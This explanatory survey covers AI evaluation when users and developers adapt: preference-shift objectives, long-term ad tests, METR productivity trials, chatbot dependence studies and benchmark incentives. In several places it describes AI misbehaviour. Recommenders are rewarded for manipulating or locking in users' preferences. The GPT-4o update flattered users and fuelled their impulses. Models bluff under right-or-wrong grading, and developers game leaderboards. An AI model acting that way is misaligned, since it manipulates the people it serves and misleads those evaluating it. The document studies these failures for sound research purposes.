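Since no horizon is safe in general, Carroll and colleagues also compare eight objectives, which differ in whose judgement counts. They use another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him, but if he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

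| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | It pays to turn people into someone who gives higher rewards | Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for every step | Earlier objections count for nothing | The system influences Bob even at a horizon of 1 |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, for every step | It locks in old preferences, or satisfies them at the expense of the later self | Derek has to remain a poet |
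| Natural-shifts reward | The people she would have become under inaction | It gives up improving on natural change, and can still reward influence | Derek again, and a trusting reader who gets clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but only policies that leave her natural evolution unchanged are allowed | It rules out helpful influence too | The trainer may never nudge Diana |
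| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | It leaves out delayed harm | A trusting reader gets clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the designers choose | Someone has to choose it, and satisfying it can still change the person | Derek, if the designers choose his ambitious self |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable state of mind, each comparing the policy with inaction | Often only inaction passes | The system may do nothing for Bob or Diana |

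These examples are tiny, but one failure is enough to show that an objective isn't safe in every case. They don't show how often an objective fails, and one that fails in one example can do well in another. For instance, a system that maximizes real-time reward doesn't influence Derek to become a poet, because he would be miserable as one.

Existing training methods don't match these objectives exactly, and the match can depend on what counts as a step. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a chatbot's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. If each word or part of a word is a step, the method resembles final reward, because the rater judges only the whole answer. Flattery early in the answer can then win the rater over before she judges it. If a whole answer is one step, the method resembles myopic reward, because training ignores the rest of the conversation.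 Carroll and colleagues base these comparisons on idealised assumptions, including that the system's data are rich enough to reveal the person's state of mind.

### Preference lock-in

Under initial reward, a system gets no credit for satisfying new preferences. This should remove its incentive to manipulate users into forming them, but it may also give the system an incentive to prevent them from forming, which is called *lock-in*.

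Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist in January, when engineers ask him what he wants and train a system to satisfy those preferences for the rest of the year. In June he starts to have doubts. The optimal policy is now to show him whatever will restore his belief. When the engineers ask again in December, he gives the same answers as in January, and they may conclude that the system hasn't affected his preferences. But stable preferences aren't evidence that a system had no influence. The engineers would need to know whether Bob would have changed his mind without it.

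Lock-in isn't always bad. Alice asked for it when she told her assistant to refuse later requests for fast food. But the assistant can't treat every old preference as a commitment of this kind. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that served those initial preferences would encourage the patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

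Derek's case is odder, because serving his initial preferences changes them. His ambitious self values a life of poetry, so the system pushes him into it. He then rates each step of that life at −10, but the objective gives his new preferences no weight, so the system keeps encouraging him. Lowering the later self's rewards by any amount would not change the optimal policy.

### Requiring every self to agree

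ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, avoids choosing between selves. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged from θ. So nobody, in any state of mind that the system could bring about, may regard the policy as worse than doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that is Pareto efficient. This means that no other passing policy would be better for one self without being worse for another.

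The rule permits some influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor's two possible future selves, the cook and the teacher, disagree about which career is better, but both think that staying undecided is worst, and so does Taylor now. The rule therefore allows an AI to encourage either career. It also never adds one self's rewards to another's, so the rewards don't need to be on the same scale.

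Only inaction passes for Bob. If the system shows him conspiracy theories on k of the H steps, natural Bob's total is 10(H − k) − 100k = 10H − 110k, which is less than the 10H he gets from inaction whenever k is at least 1.

Under ParetoUD, a self can also block a policy that would never produce that self. Suppose the system could show Bob nature documentaries, which natural Bob would love and which would not change his beliefs. Influenced Bob would hate them and prefer inaction. The system could produce influenced Bob by showing other content, so he counts as reachable, and ParetoUD rules out the documentaries. Each additional state of mind that a system can produce adds another self that could veto a policy.

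Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is very conservative. If only inaction passes, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system. That question is reasonable for a conspiracy feed, but less so for a personal trainer that people choose to use.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) aim to extend Carroll and colleagues' approach, but argue that ParetoUD would often recommend only inaction in real situations. They consider influence on preferences unavoidable and not bad in itself, so they propose limiting it rather than eliminating it. Their model separates a person's preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. It also separates the AI's actions from the interface design, because designers control the interface. The system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, but only among policies that satisfy several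 constraints.

One constraint limits conflict between the layers. If D_t measures how much the layers disagree at step t, a policy must keep

D_0 + γD_1 + γ²D_2 + … + γᵀD_T ≤ ε

where T is the last step, γ sets how much later conflict counts and ε is the most that the designers allow. Another constraint limits how much the person, at the end, regrets what happened.

Alice's assistant could pass both. At first, her cravings favour fast food and her values favour salad, so D is high. Once the assistant has soothed away her concern for health, both favour fast food, D falls to zero, and she ends up with no regrets. Kanwal and Tran intend coherence to protect a person's deeper commitments, but disagreement also falls if the system erodes those commitments. The model therefore depends heavily on its separate limits on influence, and someone has to choose how strict they are. Kanwal and Tran present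 the model as a sketch to build on, and it answers the complaint about inaction, but it requires designers to make more of the judgements that ParetoUD was meant to avoid.

### What counts as doing nothing?

Influence incentives, natural-shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all depend on the inaction policy. For a new app, inaction is roughly life without the app, but it is much harder to define for a system that millions of people already use every day. Carroll and colleagues note that studies of social media have compared recommendation algorithms with a newest-first feed, random recommendations, other recommenders and no platform at all. In their own clickbait example, they treat showing news as inaction, a choice they describe as somewhat arbitrary.

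The choice can change whether the result is positive or negative. Suppose the music service is considering a new recommender that would make jazz 14% of listening after a year. The figures for the alternatives are invented.

| What "doing nothing" means | Jazz share after a year | Influence of the new recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current recommender | 15% | −1 point |
| List the newest songs first | 10% | +4 points |
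| Close the service | 8% | +6 points |

If the baseline is the current recommender, keeping it counts as having no influence on users, however much it changes them. Constrained real-time reward would require any replacement to change them in the same way. ParetoUD would reject any replacement that users would like less in even one state of mind they could reach. With this baseline, rules meant to make engineers cautious about influence would therefore protect the current recommender's influence.

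Closing the service isn't neutral either. People who have relied on a navigation app for years may get lost without it, and someone who depends on a chatbot for company may suffer if it stops answering. Because these effects come from past use, closing the service looks worse for these people than it would for someone who had never used it. A harmful product could pass ParetoUD because giving it up is painful. Closing the service also doesn't bring back the tastes people had before they joined. A comparison that starts today can measure only new influence, because earlier influence is already part of everyone's starting point.

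Kanwal and Tran measure a system's influence against a reference policy that depends on the context. For a tutoring system, the reference could be ordinary classroom teaching, so the system wouldn't fail simply because it taught children something. This is more sensible than comparing every system with one that says nothing, but whoever chooses the reference also decides which influence counts.

A useful comparison depends on the question the evaluation has to answer. If the engineers want to know whether to replace the recommender, they should compare the new one with the current one. To find out whether personalised lists change people's tastes, they need to compare them with an unpersonalised list. To learn what the service has done to its listeners over the years, they need to compare those listeners with people who have never used it, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

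Whichever baseline the engineers use, they should report the change in preferences separately from the satisfaction score. If they combined the two into one number, a gain in satisfaction could hide a large unwanted change in preferences. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) does something similar in a mathematical model, calculating people's expected short- and long-term opinions as well as the expected utility for each policy.

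The engineers could also collect the judgements of different selves directly, by randomly assigning listeners to the current recommender, the new one or an unpersonalised list, and asking each group after some months to judge all three. If every group preferred the new recommender, the choice of judge would matter little in practice. If each group preferred whatever it had been given, the engineers would have a case of normative ambiguity, and averaging the scores would hide it. The experiment would cover only the states of mind that these three policies produce within a few months. Listeners with the unpersonalised list would also hear what their friends play and what musicians write for the main service, so the service would still influence their tastes.

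## What experiments and deployments show about users adapting

The dynamic-reward model puts everything about a user's state of mind into one variable. Real users change in several ways, and each damages an evaluation differently. Take a programmer who starts using an AI coding assistant:

| What changes | Example | Effect on an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | She learns which tasks to give the assistant, or forgets how to do them herself | A first-week test misses later gains, and a later test without AI makes the assistant look better than it is |
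| Reliance | She stops checking its code | The same assistant now lets more errors through |
| Trust | She believes that it saves more time than it does | Her ratings rise although her work is no faster |
| Preference | She comes to value finishing quickly over understanding the code | Her old and new ratings use different standards |
| Willingness to take part | She refuses to work without it | The people and tasks left in the trial are no longer typical |

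One score can reflect several of these changes in users. If a user finishes more work in June than in January, she may have become more skilled, or she may just be checking less.

### Learned responses to advertising

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes Google researchers' method for measuring what users learn from a change to a website. Users can learn to ignore search ads (*ads blindness*) or to pay them more attention (*ads sightedness*).

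An ordinary *A/B test* shows version A to one random group of users and version B to another. If it runs for months, the difference between the groups combines the direct effect of B with the effect of what its users have learned. The learned effect is often much smaller, and a change of season or a site update can shift the direct effect by more than the size of the learned effect. Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to correct for these shifts with a statistical model.

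The experimenters gave both groups the same version again after the test, so any difference in this *post-period* must come from what the groups experienced during the test. In an invented example, version A shows two ads per search and version B shows three.

| Clicks per 1,000 searches | Users who have had A | Users who have had B |
|---|---|---|
| First day of the test | 100 | 135 |
| After three months | 100 | 90 |
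| Post-period, everyone sees A | 100 | 67 |

A one-day test favours B, but after three months B's users have become a third less likely to click on an ad, and A gets more clicks.

The post-period gives no results until the test is over. To track the change during the test, Hohnhold and colleagues also drew a new group each day from users who normally saw A, and showed them B for that day only. In the example, three months into the test, that day's group would produce 135 clicks, against 90 from users who had seen B throughout. Both groups see B that day, so the difference again measures learning.

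Across ten changes to Google's ads, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along roughly exponential curves. The learning rate was about the same each time, so the eventual change can be forecast early. For example, if half of the change always appears by day 45, a 4% fall by then implies an eventual fall of 8%. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper on this work, attributes the change to the quality of the ads that users had previously seen or clicked. Google then halved the number of ads in its mobile search results over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that both users and the business benefited.

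Because the tests assigned versions at random, the results are good evidence of causation. Most tests lasted about three months, and the learned change persisted at least into the post-period. But clicks don't show how users changed; they could have become better at spotting ads or lost trust in them. The groups also consisted of cookies, the small files that identify a browser, so anyone who deleted their cookies would have dropped out of their group.

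### Programmers who won't work without AI

Google didn't need its users' agreement to show them version A, but a trial of AI assistance needs people who are willing to work without it.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report such a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Between February and June 2025, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. They first listed their tasks, and then a simulated coin toss decided for each one whether they could use AI. By fixing the tasks beforehand, the researchers avoided a problem with counting output, which AI can increase by making code longer or splitting one job into several. They measured

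S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

and found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had cut it by 20%. An evaluation that relied on their own estimates would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

The trial is evidence of causation for these developers, tasks and tools, though the tools are now old. It could not measure lasting change, because each developer worked both with and without AI, and anything she learned or forgot would affect her work in both conditions. For example, if long use of AI had weakened her unaided skills, her tasks without AI would have taken longer, making AI look more useful.

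METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reports these estimates:

| Trial and developers | Change in time when AI is allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new figures unreliable. More developers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks from the study. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

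Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI reduces eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If she keeps the last two tasks out of a randomized trial, the trial covers only the other eight, and the measured saving is 10%.

The control condition also became less reliable after tasks were randomly assigned, because some developers were less likely to finish a task if they weren't allowed to use AI. One finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the longest tasks in the control condition, the average time without AI is too low and AI looks less useful than it is. Time also became harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent ran. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but regards the data as very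 weak evidence of how large.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, gives some support to METR's explanation. It estimates a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which are the kind people were withholding. Nobody timed the withheld tasks, so the data can't show how much they would have raised the estimate.

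METR is considering shorter and more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay, and trials that give developers fixed tasks. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each developer uses AI for all of their tasks or none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect.

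Researchers can also use questionnaires, which don't require anyone to give up AI. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The original trial was under way in March 2025, and AI was slowing its developers down. The survey asked about value rather than speed, so the two results don't strictly conflict. But METR doubts that the gains are as large as respondents said, and its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates.

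### What counting code leaves out

Researchers can also study records of ordinary work, which include people who would never join a trial. But in ordinary work, developers choose when to use AI.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. A *pull request* is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers for 28 months, to April 2026. By then, active developers were writing an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2.

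AI didn't necessarily cause the whole increase. He et al. compared each developer's change after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. This reduced the estimate to 1.46 times at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He et al. argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

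He and colleagues found in their main approach that output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and that the effect grew to 1.51 times after three months and 1.99 times after nine. This could be growing skill, but the models were also improving, and productive developers may simply have used AI more. They tried to separate out the effect of new models, but a made-up release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Although it wasn't randomised, the study is fairly strong evidence that AI raised output, but it shows only an association between accumulated use and further gains.

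Meanwhile, the review process changed:

| Share of pull requests with | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. People relied more on automated review, and a merged pull request was weaker evidence of human scrutiny than before. The company had chosen to measure success by the number of merged pull requests, which couldn't show this change.

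The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It provides little evidence about slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. Counts of pull requests also leave out design work and mentoring, and they don't measure whether anyone needed the new code.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output at several later stages. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, for up to 30 weeks after adoption. These are their estimates for developers who used autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together:

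| Measure | Relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 180% rise in commits is an average of individual developers' percentage changes. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. Most developers released nothing in the weeks before adoption, and the estimate for releases excludes them.

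Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage, such as review. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. If both had equal weight at one stage, the formula for its output would be

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code and H the human effort, both equal to 1 before AI. With 2.8 times as much code and the same human effort, output rises by 24%. Even with unlimited code, it would rise by only 26%.

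The researchers in this study also had trouble finding people who weren't using AI. Developers with no visible AI use might have been using it privately, so the researchers took their comparison group from one year earlier. Anything else that changed during that year could therefore look like an effect of AI. They found very small effects when they applied the same method to two tools without AI, which is reassuring, but developers still chose whether and when to adopt. The results therefore support a causal claim less firmly than a randomised trial would, and they cover only about seven months.

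*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) reported a much smaller effect. It used a classifier to detect AI-written Python functions by 160,000 developers and estimated that AI had raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the average percentage gain among people who adopt agents, but both are estimates of how much more code people write with AI.

These counts don't measure whether people use the software. Demirer and colleagues checked four app marketplaces and found more new apps overall but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The new apps might be poor, or people might take longer to discover them, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

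### A chatbot update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot *sycophantic*, or too inclined to please users. It flattered them, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed its tests. Training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, results on fixed datasets generally looked good, and the small number of users in an A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well.

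Like the new reward, the A/B test used thumbs ratings. It also used direct comparisons of answers and data on how much people used the model. If the reward had taught the model to flatter people for a thumbs-up, that would have shown up as an improvement in the test.

The developers had also tested several changes separately, including the new reward and a better use of memory, and each had looked beneficial. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Separate-contract analysis has the same weakness, which in this case appeared among the parts of a single training process.

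In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. The episode is not evidence that users changed, because the ChatGPT update was available for only a few days and OpenAI's early assessment of the causes did not isolate them experimentally.

### Weeks with a chatbot

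People's immediate reactions can favour sycophancy even when it might harm their relationships. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) includes a study in which participants considered hypothetical conflicts with other people. These are some of its estimates, on the study's rating scales and after accounting for participants' traits and how human the chatbot sounded:

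| Participants' rating | Effect of sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +0.62 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +0.76 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.12 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.43 |

A satisfaction score would reflect the first effect but miss the last. The study compares sycophantic with non-sycophantic answers, so it provides evidence about causation, but it measured what people said they would do. It doesn't show that they later neglected their friends or came to depend on a chatbot.

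Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used GPT-4o every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or free conversation. At the end, neutral-voice users scored 0.07 lower than text users on a five-point scale of emotional dependence, and engaging-voice users scored 0.11 lower. On a four-point loneliness scale, the two groups scored 0.04 and 0.03 lower than text users. These small effects faded or reversed among people who used the chatbot for longer each day.

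The comparison also controls for daily use, which the assigned version affected. People spent 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. If a voice makes people talk longer, and talking longer makes them more dependent, controlling for time leaves out part of the voice's effect. The coefficients therefore don't measure the full effect of giving someone a voice chatbot, even though the assignment was random.

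In Fang and colleagues' four-week chatbot study, each extra minute of daily use was associated with 0.10 more emotional dependence and slightly more loneliness. Participants chose how long to talk, so longer use may not have caused these differences, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Participants' average loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but without a group that had no chatbot, the researchers couldn't rule out holidays or the season as the cause. They also first measured dependence after a week of use, so they could have missed any earlier change.

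*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a trial that included such a group. The researchers randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI talked to it every other day for three weeks and answered questions after each session, after each week and at the end. The paper concludes that talking to other people came to feel harder and less rewarding for users of the sycophantic AI. Random assignment and repeated measurements can show that a chatbot caused a change over the three weeks. To find out whether the change lasts, researchers could add a post-period like Google's, in which everyone uses the same chatbot or none.

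## How evaluations change the incentives of those they measure

AI developers also adapt to evaluations. Scores affect which models customers buy, which companies investors fund and which training runs developers keep. An evaluation that ranks today's models accurately can therefore become less accurate once developers use it to build the next ones.

### Three laws about measures under pressure

Three ideas from economics and social science describe this problem. People often treat them as one idea, but they make different claims.

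*Goodhart's law*, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975, is the principle that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. The law concerns the link between a measure and what it stands for.

In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more likely it is to distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. This is now known as *Campbell's law*.

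In the *Lucas critique*, published in 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a model fitted to people's past behaviour may give wrong predictions about a new policy, because people choose their behaviour to suit the policy in force.

All three can apply to the same benchmark, such as SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model reads a report of a bug or missing feature and changes the code. It solves the problem if the new code passes hidden tests. The cases below are invented.

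| Idea | What might happen with SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Goodhart's law | Among past models, those with higher scores also wrote more useful code. Developers start to keep whichever training run scores highest, and the scores then say less about usefulness. |
| Campbell's law | A company ties bonuses to the score. Its staff let solutions leak into the training data, and they neglect work that the benchmark leaves out, such as documentation. |
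| Lucas critique | An analyst sees that models attempt nearly every problem and predicts that they will still do so if wrong answers lose points. Developers train their models to skip hard problems, and the prediction fails. |

Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody cheats. If a developer picks the best of many training runs, some of that run's lead is probably luck. The Lucas critique can apply even when the score stays as accurate as before. In the example, the new rule might even improve the benchmark, and only the analyst's forecast would become less accurate.

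### When guessing pays

A scoring rule can encourage bad behaviour even if every mark is correct. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing an answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing scores 0.2 on average and saying "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer costs 0.5 points, the guess scores

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2

so the model does better to abstain. In general, with a chance p of being right and a penalty k for being wrong, answering scores p − (1 − p)k on average. This is above zero only if p is more than k/(1 + k), which is one third when k is 0.5.

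The scoring rule can change which model wins. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 8 right and 32 wrong, and scores 68. With a penalty of 0.5 points for each wrong answer, the guesser falls to 52 and loses.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this argument to explain why language models state falsehoods with confidence. They trace the errors first to *pretraining*, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. A model that produced only true statements could also be used to tell true statements from false ones. But some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model that has rarely or never seen the date can't tell it from the alternatives. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues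 expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. They prove that if a test gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for abstaining but might still have ranked "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a falsehood. Some tests include the scoring rule in the prompt. One is a mathematics benchmark by the research organisation Epoch AI, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or none, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

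Kalai and colleagues doubt that extra tests for hallucination will help much while most other benchmarks reward guessing. They propose changing the main benchmarks so that each question states a confidence threshold t and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then raises a model's expected score only if its confidence exceeds t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for 90%. (The paper gives 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) If the penalty were hidden, the best-scoring model would depend on its size, with higher penalties favoring more cautious models. Stating the threshold lets one model do best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers.

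The proof is sound, but it concerns the best response to a test and doesn't measure how much of today's hallucination comes from benchmarks. Measuring that would require training copies of one model under different scoring rules. Developers can also penalise errors in their own training, whatever the public benchmarks do. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument about grading but adds that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. A company that trained on such ratings would still reward bluffing, even if every benchmark penalised errors.

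More recent measurements fit this account but don't test its cause. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers expressed no doubt. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% compared with 40.2%), but hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.56 where chance is 0.5. The models also tended to guess what an ambiguous question meant. Only 5.7% of the answers they attempted stated the assumption or mentioned the missing context, neither of which earns extra credit on a test that marks answers only right or wrong.

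### Publishing only the best result

Developers can also raise a score by choosing which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena, users write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several models privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In the researchers' simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also submitted variants to the real leaderboard and found that a company could gain an advantage even from identical ones.

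Identical models can differ in score because different users vote on them. If chance alone gives each model's score a standard deviation of 20 points, the best score of ten identical models will be about 31 points above their true level on average, and the best of three about 17. The statistical method behind the ratings assumes that the published results are a fair sample. A company that hides its nine lower scores breaks this assumption, even if every vote is honest.

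Private testing gives a company more attempts than rivals without the same access, and it shows the company what this leaderboard's voters like. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects that are popular there. A defender of private testing could answer that developers should try several versions and release the best. If the versions really differ, users get a better model. If they differ only by luck, the lead should fade as the released model collects new votes, though the company still gets the publicity of a high debut.

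### A simulated market for AI models

Researchers can't rerun the real AI industry with different benchmarks, so Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) built a simulated one in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. The simulation contains six model developers ("providers"), an evaluator, a news outlet, a regulator and four types of funder. The customers form 51 segments, which combine 17 kinds of use, such as healthcare or software development, with different attitudes to leaderboards and to switching provider. The simulation runs for 40 rounds, each representing one month, and the number of benchmarks grows from four to 13.

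Each provider's model has a *capability vector* c, a list of six numbers for reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work (using tools to carry out tasks in several steps). Each benchmark has a list of weights w for the same six capabilities. A measured score is

c · w + noise

where c · w means multiplying each capability by its weight and adding up the results. The leaderboard shows the highest score that a provider has achieved so far, so a lucky result stays. Providers never see the weights. They start with a rough idea of them and revise it when a score surprises them.

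Customers have weights too, which represent their needs. On average, the benchmarks emphasise different capabilities from those that customers need:

| Capability | Average weight in the 13 benchmarks | Customers' average need |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.26 | 0.18 at the start |
| Coding | 0.18 | 0.13 at the start |
| Communication | 0.17 | 0.27 at the start, 0.20 at the end |
| Safety | 0.15 | 0.16 at the start, 0.22 at the end |

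In the simulation, providers decide which capabilities to improve by giving 80% of the weight to their beliefs about the benchmarks and 20% to signals from customers. The researchers set these weights themselves, so the simulation can't show how strongly real companies would chase scores, only what might follow if they did.

High scores attract customers, and a larger market share brings revenue. Funders respond to market share, incidents and press coverage, and funders played by language models also read the leaderboard. Revenue and funding pay for research, which raises capabilities and, in turn, scores. The simulation limits this growth. Quadrupling the budget only doubles a model's rate of improvement, and progress slows as capabilities approach their maximum of 1. Bad news can also reverse the growth. In one run, a critical incident reduced the leading provider's market share by 36 percentage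 points in a month.

For each benchmark, the researchers then measure the *score-satisfaction gap*, which is the published score minus the satisfaction of customers whose needs resemble the benchmark's weights. The simulation calculates satisfaction from a model's true capabilities. A positive gap means customers get less than the score indicates.

Language models (mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6) make the decisions of the providers, regulator and funders in one set of runs, and fixed rules make them in another. The rules are much cheaper to run, so the researchers ran them 50 times under each condition, compared with ten times for Sonnet.

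### Private tests and the Clinical Reasoning case

A *holdout* is test material that the evaluator withholds from those being evaluated, often to stop developers from training on the questions. When Dave and colleagues moved all 13 benchmarks from public to private in the runs with language models, the gap shrank on ten benchmarks. It widened on Clinical Reasoning, Legal Reasoning and Instruction Following in all ten runs.

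The Clinical Reasoning benchmark mainly tests medical knowledge, with public weights of 0.65 for knowledge and 0.20 for reasoning. But the full set of benchmarks rewards reasoning more than knowledge, so providers have become better at reasoning. The private version of Clinical Reasoning shifts some weight from knowledge to reasoning, so scores rise even though the models know no more medicine.

In an invented example, a provider scores 0.8 on reasoning and 0.6 on everything else. The private test moves 0.20 of the weight from knowledge to reasoning.

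| | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on reasoning | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Weight on everything else | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Score | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Satisfaction of similar customers | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Gap | 0.02 | 0.06 |

When a benchmark mainly tests something providers are good at, the same kind of shift gives more weight to their weaker capabilities, so scores fall and a positive gap shrinks.

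This result depends on the simulation giving private tests different weights from public ones; keeping the questions secret isn't enough to produce it. The differences in weights represent several things at once, including leaked questions, practice on similar tasks and a different choice of questions. When Dave and colleagues left the weights unchanged and only made providers wait longer for their scores, each gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs, about as often as it might by chance. That version would be the closer match for an evaluator that selected private questions at random from the same pool as the public ones, if none had leaked.

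The researchers wrote the private weights by hand and did not test whether any real benchmark shifts credit in this way. The ten-to-three split also depends on who the customers are. When the researchers measured the gap only for customers with a strong need for safety, four of the 13 benchmarks switched groups.

### How much of the result is feedback?

The gap could have changed because providers built different models in response to the private tests, or because the private tests gave the same models different marks. To separate these effects, Dave and colleagues took the capabilities at the end of a run and scored them with both sets of weights. Write c for the final capabilities under public tests and c′ for those under private tests, and w and w′ for the two sets of weights. Apart from noise, the change in score is

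c′ · w′ − c · w = c · (w′ − w) + (c′ − c) · w′

The first term on the right is the effect of the new marking, and the second is the effect of different capabilities. Satisfaction can change only through capabilities.

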